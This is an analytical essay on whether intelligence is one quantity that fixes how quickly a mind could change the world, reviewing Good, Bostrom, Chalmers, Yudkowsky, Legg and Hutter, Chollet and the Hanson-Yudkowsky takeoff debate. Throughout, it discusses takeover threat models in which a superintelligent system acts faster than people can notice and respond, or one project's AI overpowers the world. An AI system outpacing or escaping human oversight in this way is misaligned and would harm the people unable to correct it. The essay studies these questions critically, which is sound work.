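# Is Intelligence a Single Quantity That Sets How Fast a Mind Can Change the World?

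## The claim that one quantity sets how fast a mind can change the world

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Many arguments about what such a system could do assume the single-factor claim, which is that one quantity, general intelligence, sets how much an agent can change the world in a given time. They also assume that a machine could have far more of this quantity than people do. If the single-factor claim is right, a system with a thousand times the human amount could carry out a plan before people realized it had one.

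Critics answer with the bundle view, which holds that "intelligence" names many separate abilities and stores of knowledge that need not increase together. A machine could therefore be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and still be a poor negotiator. Critics add that much work consists of waiting for things that thinking can't speed up, such as a cell culture growing or a planning committee reaching a decision.

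The claim matters in practice because people need time to notice what a machine is doing, decide how to respond and carry out the response. Courts, engineers and governments would have time to step in if a machine took three years to do something dangerous, but probably not if it took three days.

### The argument in five steps

Authors rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

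1. One scale orders all minds, from mice through people to machines.
2. A mind's place on that scale drives its performance in every domain, from chemistry to persuasion.
3. What a mind achieves equals its level on the scale multiplied by the time it works.
4. Machines can rise far above the human level.
5. Such a machine would therefore do in days what takes people years, and would finish before people could respond.

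Step 3 contains the arithmetic. Suppose a typical person has level 1 and a machine has level L. A job that takes the person time T takes the machine T/L, and the machine finishes unopposed if T/L is shorter than the response time. If L is 1,000, the machine does a year of human work in just under nine hours. If officials need a week to notice and act, the machine has done about nineteen years' worth of work by then.

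The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to stating step 3 in *Superintelligence* (2009), a three-page essay that shares its title with his later book. He calls human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. In one of the essay's scenarios, machines go from roughly human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and could then quickly develop molecular manufacturing, weapons of all kinds and self-replicating space probes. Yet the essay defines intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, which sounds a lot like a bundle. A review on the website Fourmilab of Bostrom's later book states step 5 bluntly, saying that the jump to superintelligence may take seconds to hours, so that society has no time to adapt or interfere.

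### Good's explosion and Bostrom's definition

Step 4 usually rests on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations of the passage omit that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

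Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century. Some of Good's other remarks, quoted at organism.earth, fit a single scale less well. Good wrote that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that people have the advantage in imagination. Good also expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

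In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument and stated its assumptions that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He also identified the assumption the argument depends on most, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether this thesis holds makes a large difference to the outcome. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations multiply intelligence nearly 14,000-fold. Chalmers also considers a case where the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, and intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

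The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reports a model from Bostrom's book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument but disputes that it would grow this way. The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that intelligence can rise so far because he sees it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is already very round. Alex Towell quotes this remark in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly disagrees with it.

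The usual definition of superintelligence comes from that same book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). A superintelligence is an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) points to a second wording, which Bostrom admits is vague. It covers intellects far ahead of today's best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition needs "many domains" because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

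Neither wording mentions a scale. Both compare machines with people one domain at a time. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky 2016) does the same, requiring that in every cognitive domain a machine be either far better than all humans or optimal. The "optimal" clause covers games like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on perfect play. A machine that is ahead in every domain is ahead however one weights the domains, so the definition does not need step 1. The definition leaves open how much sooner the machine would get things done.

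### Three meanings of "a single factor"

People who argue over whether intelligence is "one thing" may have any of three claims in mind.

A *ranking* shows only that minds can be ordered. The decathlon ranks athletes by their total points, but those points don't cause their performance.

A *common cause* is one underlying property that produces performance on many tasks. A car's engine power, for example, affects its acceleration, its top speed and the weight it can tow.

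A *multiplier* is a quantity that sets results per unit of time, so doubling it doubles the results in the same time. Engine power is a poor multiplier in city traffic, where fast and slow cars take equally long to reach the office.

Step 1 needs a ranking, step 2 needs a common cause and step 3 needs a multiplier. A two-line example shows that a ranking can hold where a multiplier fails:

Chemist A outscores chemist B on every test of thinking. Both must wait thirty days for the same kind of crystal to grow, so both make one crystal a month.

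Chemist A ranks higher, and a single property of A's brain may well explain why, but the two chemists still produce the same amount.

The ratio between two minds' intelligence scores depends on the scale. Suppose three minds score 10, 100 and 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, they score 1, 2 and 3. The order is the same, but the top score is now three times the bottom one instead of a hundred times. Chalmers makes the related point that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. Anyone who multiplies a level of intelligence by a time therefore has to say which scale the level is on and why results follow that scale.

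### Three conceptions in one book

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, argues that Bostrom's book uses three different conceptions of intelligence and switches between them to suit the argument. It gives page numbers for each conception and rates how plausible four outcomes would be under each. The "superpowers" in the table are Bostrom's six strategic abilities: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

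| Conception of intelligence | Quick takeoff | All superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks (p. 22) | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| A measurable quantity on one dimension (pp. 70, 76) | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (p. 107) | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

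No row makes every outcome likely, which is the critic's complaint, though the critic admits that the ratings are vague and subjective.

The conceptions of intelligence support different steps of the argument about speed. Defining intelligence as ability at all human tasks supports the phrase "every domain" in step 2, but only by definition, without identifying a common cause of those abilities. Steps 1 and 3 need intelligence to be a one-dimensional quantity. So does step 4, because an equation in which intelligence grows in proportion to its current level needs a variable for intelligence. Skill at planning would help with step 3 wherever bad planning is what slows the work, but Bostrom's book uses this conception mainly to support the thesis that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal.

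The critic argues that growth in intelligence is doubtful whether intelligence is many skills or one quantity. If it is a wide mix of skills, there may be no general way to increase it, and no reason to expect one improvement to speed up the next. If it is a single quantity, a machine might have plenty of it, pass IQ tests easily, and still be useless at building better AI. A commenter under the post called the "single quantity" issue a red herring, since an AI could improve itself on several variables at once.

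Bostrom had anticipated some of this. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had argued that Bostrom's book assumes intelligence has "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, cites a passage where Bostrom calls one-dimensionality inessential and says one could represent a mind's abilities as a "hypersurface in a multidimensional space". Elsewhere Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could do.

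MIRI also prefers a version of the explosion argument in which Chalmers drops the word "intelligence". In this version, better programmers write still better programmers, and whatever reasoning abilities correlate with programming ability improve too. The argument then relies on correlations between abilities instead of a single scale, and Chalmers says it is far from trivial that correlations found in people would hold in machines.

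### Altman's logarithm

More recently, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treated intelligence as a single quantity in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used ...". Those resources are chiefly data and the computing power needed to train and run the model. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100.

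That would look like a bad investment if not for another of Altman's observations, that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, then the resources needed grow exponentially with intelligence. Value that grows faster than any exponential must eventually exceed those resources, and even their square or cube. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

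This is a bolder relation than step 3, where results rise only in proportion to the level. But it concerns value and includes no measure of time. Altman wrote in the essay that the world "will not change all at once" and that the effects will be uneven, with some industries changing very little. He also expected AI software engineers to be great at some things and surprisingly bad at others, even though the essay uses a single number for what goes into a model.

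### The bundle view and its parts

Those who prefer the bundle view usually divide what people call intelligence into three parts.

*Domain knowledge* is what a mind already knows about a subject. A brilliant newcomer to tax law still has to read the tax code, and some knowledge isn't written down and has to be learned by trying things out. Trying things out adds waiting time, the part of a task spent on outside events, which faster thinking does not shorten.

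*Thinking speed* is the number of mental steps a mind takes per second. Chalmers treats it as independent of intelligence, so a machine that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book counts speed as one of three forms of superintelligence, alongside collective and quality superintelligence.

*Separate skills* are abilities such as programming, persuading or reading a map, which a mind may have in any combination. MIRI accepts that skills can be separate in this way, and expects general AI to specialise in some domains and neglect others.

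Altman's formula is about as close as any prominent writer has recently come to the plain single-factor claim. Davis and the forum critic are closer to the bundle view, as is the economist Robin Hanson, who attributes a mind's power to its many separate modules. A third group rejects the single quantity but keeps the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer no to the title question.

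*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, calls the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity a quibble. It borrows a parody in which sceptics deny that any machine could be larger than a person, since "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume. A commenter still argues that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, and that a system attempting something really big will run into trouble with things it does very badly, which makes the danger look stranger without removing it.

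Different evidence bears on different steps. Formal definitions of intelligence bear on step 1, because a definition that gives any agent a single number would supply the scale. Human test scores, comparisons with other animals and AI benchmark results bear on step 2, the claim that one thing drives performance everywhere. Arguments from economics and engineering about how abilities accumulate bear on steps 2 and 4. The evidence relevant to step 3 is how much of a job is thinking and how much is waiting. The evidence relevant to step 5 is the record of machines at work, including how many hours they took and how many hours people took to notice.

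## Definitions that reduce intelligence to one number

Several AI researchers have proposed definitions of intelligence that would give a number to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. Such a definition would supply the single scale in step 1 of the argument. Step 3, in which achievement equals level times working time, also requires that number to measure how much the agent gets done per hour.

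### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering events towards preferred outcomes. "Cross-domain" means being able to do this in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can watch both and learn to build either. "Efficient" means using few resources, including time.

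Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Optimization* describes a way to measure optimisation power. It uses the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent reached. The smaller this share, the greater the optimisation power. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the share's reciprocal. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the agent's, the agent has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Twenty bits corresponds to about one in a million. Almost no arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms is a working car, so even a mediocre car represents an enormous number of bits.

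The number doesn't always match how difficult people would call a task. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet this task takes real work while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. Someone who tried strings blindly, hearing only "pass" or "fail", would find it harder than the second. That seems right, but it means a count of bits describes an outcome, and we can infer little from it about the mind that produced the outcome without knowing how that mind searched.

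It can also be unclear who or what should be credited with the bits. Another commenter pointed out that the same person would build a much better vehicle today than in the early 1900s, thanks to other people's discoveries. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. He said this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" instead of optimisers.

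### How the bits grow with time

The simplest way to search is to try things at random and keep the best. On average, a share of 1/(n+1) of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the best of n random tries, so n tries give about log2(n+1) bits. Doubling the time therefore adds only one bit, since 1,023 tries give about 10 bits and 2,047 give about 11.

If a person makes ninety random tries a day, the best of them after a year is worth about 15 bits. A machine that works a thousand times as fast reaches about 25 bits in the same time. Step 3 implies that the machine should achieve a thousand times as much, but on this scale it achieves less than twice as much.

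But the logarithm is optional, and Yudkowsky presents it that way. Without it, the person has hit a target of one in 33,000 and the machine a target of one in 33 million, which is a thousandfold difference. So the same search fits step 3 on one scale but not on the other. Neither scale measures how much more useful the rarer outcome is. The best of 33 million random bridge designs might be only slightly better than the best of 33,000, or it might stand up where the other would collapse.

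A better search method can gain far more bits in the same number of steps. One way to find the number between 1 and 2 whose square is 2 is to guess at random. Another is to try the middle of the range, check whether its square is too big or too small, discard the wrong half and repeat, which gains about one bit per step. Newton's method draws the tangent to the curve at each guess and takes the point where that line crosses the target as the next guess. Starting from 1.5, it gives 1.4167, then 1.414216, and then an answer correct to eleven decimal places, a gain of about 38 bits in three steps.

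| Method | What it learns from each guess | Steps to reach 38 bits | Effect of doubling the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | How close the guess is | About 275 billion | Adds one bit |
| Halving the range | Whether the guess is too high or too low | About 38 | Doubles the bits |
| Newton's method | The slope at the guess | 3 | Raises 38 bits to over 300 |

Yudkowsky makes the same contrast in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Natural selection moves along a smooth slope by trying small changes, while a human engineer can work out the slope and curvature and make a large jump.

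This partly supports the single-factor claim, since a cleverer mind may find a better method, and here the method matters far more than any plausible gain in speed. But better methods depend on what can be learned from wrong guesses. Suppose a lock has 38 switches and either opens or stays shut, so a wrong combination doesn't show how close it was or which way to adjust it. Without some other clue, even the cleverest mind has to go through the combinations. Its only advantage over a random guesser is that it never repeats one, which halves the average number of tries. Someone who knows Newton's method is about 90 billion times as fast as a random guesser at finding square roots, but only about twice as fast at opening the lock. Step 3 needs a single value of L for the machine, and these two problems give very different values.

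### Dividing by the resources used

The second half of Yudkowsky's definition divides optimisation power by the resources used. Something like this is necessary, because natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms. As a commenter on *Optimization* noted, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything if one ignores time and resources.

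However, dividing bits by tries gives odd results. The random searcher above earns 10 bits in 1,023 tries, or 0.0098 bits per try. After 2,047 tries it has 11 bits, or 0.0054 bits per try. Its rating falls by almost half when it searches for longer, even though its method stays the same.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "makes little sense", and Yudkowsky largely agreed, calling the method "very naive". In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since a random searcher would need about a trillion times as many tries to get from 40 bits to 80. Hanson proposed using a production function, which economists use to describe how much a system produces at a given task, depending on its inputs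 and design. Yudkowsky answered that economists also divide when they calculate output per extra unit of input, and that the products of thought are hard to count, since a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the first.

He eventually came close to giving up the number, writing that he might have to be content with a "partial ordering". In a partial ordering, one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources, but some pairs of minds can't be ranked. This doesn't assign each mind a number, so it gives no value of L to use in step 3.

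### Legg and Hutter's weighted sum

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter count an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula. An environment is anything that trades signals with an agent: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The total reward from one environment can never exceed 1. The intelligence of agent π is then

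Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Simple environments count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

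Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the top score. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment.

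Legg and Hutter say the measure allows direct comparisons "on a single scale", as step 1 requires. It doesn't help with step 3, because the formula leaves out computing time. Agent and environment take turns, so the environment waits while the agent computes. An agent that ponders each move for a century gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond. Legg and Hutter left out computing time deliberately, because they consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They remark that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They would also accept an enormous table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough.

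The measure does reflect how few *turns* an agent needs to learn, but which agent is better can depend on how many turns are counted. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that averages 0.2 for 80 turns while it explores and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second overtakes it after turn 640. Legg and Hutter require each environment's rewards to already reflect the relative value of earning early or late, so their measure assumes this value rather than determining it.

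### Changing the reference machine

K(μ) depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is usually harmless when measuring complexity. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, as in this simple example with two environments. Agent P earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q earns 0.2 and 0.8. On one machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 bit and 3 bits long, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and P's weighted total is 0.46 to Q's 0.20. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and Q leads by 0.43 to 0.16.

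Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score can depend to an extreme degree on the choice of reference machine. For any strategy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. There are also machines on which AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, scores close to zero while the best possible score is close to 1. To show this, they use an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

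Leike and Hutter call the rigged machines unnatural, but they point out that nobody has managed to define a natural one, and that a serious attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 failed. Requiring that the machines can imitate each other with short programs doesn't help much either. One kind of rigged machine in their proofs needs only ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, yet it can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary strategy as long as AIXI expects that strategy to yield at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the machine can alter rankings, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines. They may well be right. The 2015 result shows that the formula leaves somebody to choose the machine, though it doesn't show that any sensible choice would rank Deep Blue above a person.

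Every score on this measure is also below 1, which makes it hard to speak of a machine with a thousand times human intelligence. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" way of setting the weights that gives an agent acting purely at random a score of 1/2, so no agent can score even twice as high as that.

### Chollet's efficiency at learning

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. A developer can "buy" high performance at almost any one task by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice, and the resulting program may be good for nothing else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, the system's score is roughly

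skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

which one then multiplies by the value of the task and averages over a chosen set of tasks. Difficulty of generalising is how far the final test differs from the practice. Experience is the amount of relevant information that was new to the learner, so a repetitive lesson doesn't count against someone who understood it the first time.

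Suppose two learners reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. One needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 3. Their denominators, knowledge plus experience, are 2 and 4, so the first is twice as intelligent with respect to this game.

Chollet's formula doesn't count time. He lists time, computation, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful target for research. Someone who masters a game in ten rounds, with a year's thought between rounds, can therefore outscore someone who needs a hundred rounds in one afternoon.

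Still, Chollet's definition bears more directly on the argument about speed than Legg and Hutter's does, because gaining experience often takes time. If each experiment takes a month, a chemist who needs three experiments finishes in a quarter of the time of one who needs twelve. The gain stops when the number of experiments can't fall any further, which fits Chollet's view of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound.

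Chollet would compare two systems only if they can learn the same tasks, start from similar knowledge and reach the same standard. He thinks it is meaningless to compare the learning efficiency of systems that end up at vastly different levels, so a machine far beyond any human expert could be compared with people only at the standards people reach. He also rejects any single absolute scale of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, a seemingly similar problem, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He thinks human intelligence is general only over the range of things people do, and that which range one values is "entirely subjective".

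*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a paper written as a dialogue. One of its speakers accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad notion can be reduced to it.

### Who chooses the weights?

Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, and Chollet has to choose task values. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think any such number will involve a choice of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they accept that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and that it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. But they think there are a great many goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. If a "Model X" gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about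 as plausible and gives a very different result.

They call AI "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman in some areas and fails surprisingly in others, in patterns unlike those of humans. They also point out that the exponential growth in step 4 requires a linear ordering.

How much is lost by reducing intelligence to one number depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If a system that is better at one thing is nearly always better at the others, most ways of weighting the abilities will rank systems similarly, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The main evidence on how strong they are comes from the general factor in human tests and the uneven profiles of AI models.

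One response is to drop the word "intelligence" and keep the average. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring a model's "generality", starting from its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest, so the paper also measures how success falls as tasks get harder. This approach avoids any claim about a hidden common cause, but somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

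### Order without quantity

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, it might still make no sense to say that one mind has ten times as much intelligence as another. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that anyone who claims to measure an attribute must first show that it is a quantity, and only then build an instrument to measure it.

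A quantity needs additive structure as well as order. Length has both. Two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning. Mineral hardness, when judged by which mineral scratches which, has only an order. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but scratching doesn't show how many times harder diamond is. Numbering the minerals from 1 to 10 doesn't make the ratios between those numbers meaningful.

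Michell thinks psychologists have mostly failed to test whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities at all. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he blames a definition that S. S. Stevens published in 1946, which calls measurement "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under that definition, numbering minerals according to a rule counts as measurement. Some specialists reply that certain statistical models of test answers can check for the additive structure a quantity must have, at least when combined with other assumptions.

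Bits of optimisation power can be meaningfully added. If two goals are independent and each has a one-in-1,024 chance of being achieved at random, the chance of achieving both is about one in a million, so 10 bits plus 10 bits makes 20. But these bits measure how improbable an outcome is. A mind that produced 20 bits doesn't necessarily have twice as much of anything as one that produced 10, and a random searcher needs about a thousand times as many tries to reach 20 bits as to reach 10. Step 3 requires evidence that levels of intelligence themselves add up or multiply in this way, and that achievement per hour rises in proportion, but none of the three definitions shows this.

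The philosopher Tim Crane goes further than any of these critics. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), an interview with Alex Arnold, he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think intelligently or unintelligently, and someone who is hopeless at logic can be very good at understanding other people. Crane sees no hidden nature of intelligence for scientists to discover, and no single scale with David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence, and no singularity.

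The first conclusion doesn't follow, since Bostrom's definition doesn't rely on a scale. Crane accepts that there are real questions about cognitive capacities, and one of them is whether a machine can out-argue every lawyer and out-design every chemist, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligent". The argument is stronger against the idea of an intelligence explosion, because that idea requires a quantity that can grow.

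### Ranking without a scale

It is possible to rank some minds without weights or units. Suppose three systems have these scores in three domains:

| System | Chemistry | Persuasion | Programming | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8.3 | 9.0 |

B beats A if the domains count equally, and A beats B if chemistry counts for 60 percent. A overtakes B once chemistry's weight passes 37.5 percent, which is close to the third it gets under equal weighting. Changing the units can also reverse the ranking. Squaring every score keeps the order within each domain, but A then beats B even with equal weights. So there is no good answer to whether A or B is more intelligent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint applies in full.

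C, however, scores higher than A and B in every domain, so it ranks above them under any positive weights. Squaring the scores, or stretching them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change this. This relation, called dominance, avoids the problem of choosing weights. It also avoids Michell's objection, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

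It does depend on a limited list of domains. Leike and Hutter also proved that across all computable environments no agent dominates any other. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes such environments, so it is essential to the definition. The word "virtually" allows exceptions, but a machine that is far ahead in almost everything still wins under most weightings that anyone would propose. If C scored 4 in programming instead of 7, for example, it would no longer dominate B, but B would come out ahead only if programming counted for more than about 82 percent of the total weight, with the rest split evenly.

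But dominance doesn't measure how much faster C acts. Suppose that B needs 100 days for a typical job in each domain. C also dominates B in speed whether it needs 95 days or two and a half hours. Officials who take a week to notice and respond would have about three months to spare if C needs 95 days, but if it needs two and a half hours, C would finish long before they responded.

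## The case that intelligence is many separate skills, and the reply

How soon a machine could dominate people depends partly on whether its abilities improve together or one at a time. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about this on a blog in 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. Hanson thinks broad ability comes from many separate skills, each of which takes its own work to improve. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights into how to build a mind could raise its ability at nearly everything.

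Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree most about the chance of a *local takeoff*, in which one project's AI goes within days or months from modest ability to being more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "foom". Hanson accepts that machines will eventually do almost every mental task better than people, so the dispute is about how fast this will happen and whether one project could do it alone. He told Chalmers that the conclusion of the explosion argument was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce the same result anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, they would rise 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person that he had in mind.

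### No theory of betterness

Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) opens with a parable in which someone discovers a general theory of how to make things better. She applies it to her health, her wealth and her work habits, and then to the theory itself. After a few rounds she is so good at business, politics or war that she can take over the world.

The story sounds silly because nobody expects to find such a theory. "Better" mostly expresses what people want, and a better joke has little in common with a better investment. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly the same kind of word, meaning mentally better at many things. Making something generally smarter requires improving many capabilities, and most useful theories help with only a few of them.

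He allows one exception. When a drug that has left someone barely able to think wears off, many abilities return together. In such cases one cause does affect everything, but removing it only returns the person to normal. Similarly, replacing a flat battery gets a whole car working again, but a battery with ten times the charge wouldn't make the car ten times as fast.

One commenter on Hanson's blog objected that the parable is unfair because a mechanism of betterness isn't a coherent idea. A better cup of tea and a better planet share no underlying mechanism that anyone could improve. But the idea of a mechanism that supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour is reasonable, the commenter argued, and improving it might improve them all. Hanson replied that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add much power.

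The commenter seems right that the two ideas differ. A person's ability to learn helps with both chess and French, and nothing comparable links tea and planets. But a coherent idea may still describe nothing real, and Hanson had only said he wanted clearer signs of such a theory before worrying about it. Another commenter thought AI developers could do without a theory. If they had a program that worked like a brain, they could add some neurons, see whether it ran mazes better and keep whatever helped. This turned out to resemble how people built language models more than anything in the parable did.

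### Thousands of modules and one small project

Hanson gave a more detailed argument in 2014, in response to Bostrom's book. He uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. Brains perform these tasks by combining modules, specialised parts that evolution has refined. Most tasks use several modules, so he expects test scores to correlate even if the modules vary independently. Computers combine modules too, and programmers have spent about seventy years building libraries of them.

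A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Programmers try to write modules that work everywhere, but this is hard, and much of their work is making slightly different versions of old modules for new settings. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice between sensible architectures, the overall plans for how the parts fit together, make a huge difference.

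He compares believers in a local takeoff to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

The other half of Hanson's argument is that a project would have to improve much faster than its rivals. Suppose it starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's ability to improve software. To overtake everyone else, it has to double that ability 17 more times than they do. If it has thirty days, it needs a doubling about every 42 hours, while the world economy takes around fifteen years to double. The project also has to keep its discoveries to itself, because if everyone copies a discovery that doubles productivity, the project's share doesn't change. But a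 project that doesn't sell its improvements has less money for the next ones.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses a real attempt at something similar. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and the tools never made the team radically productive. Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have changed this. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

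Yudkowsky attributed this to weak feedback. A mouse may help a programmer work faster, but it leaves the programmer's brain unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the system that does the rewriting. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large each improvement would be, which was Hanson's question.

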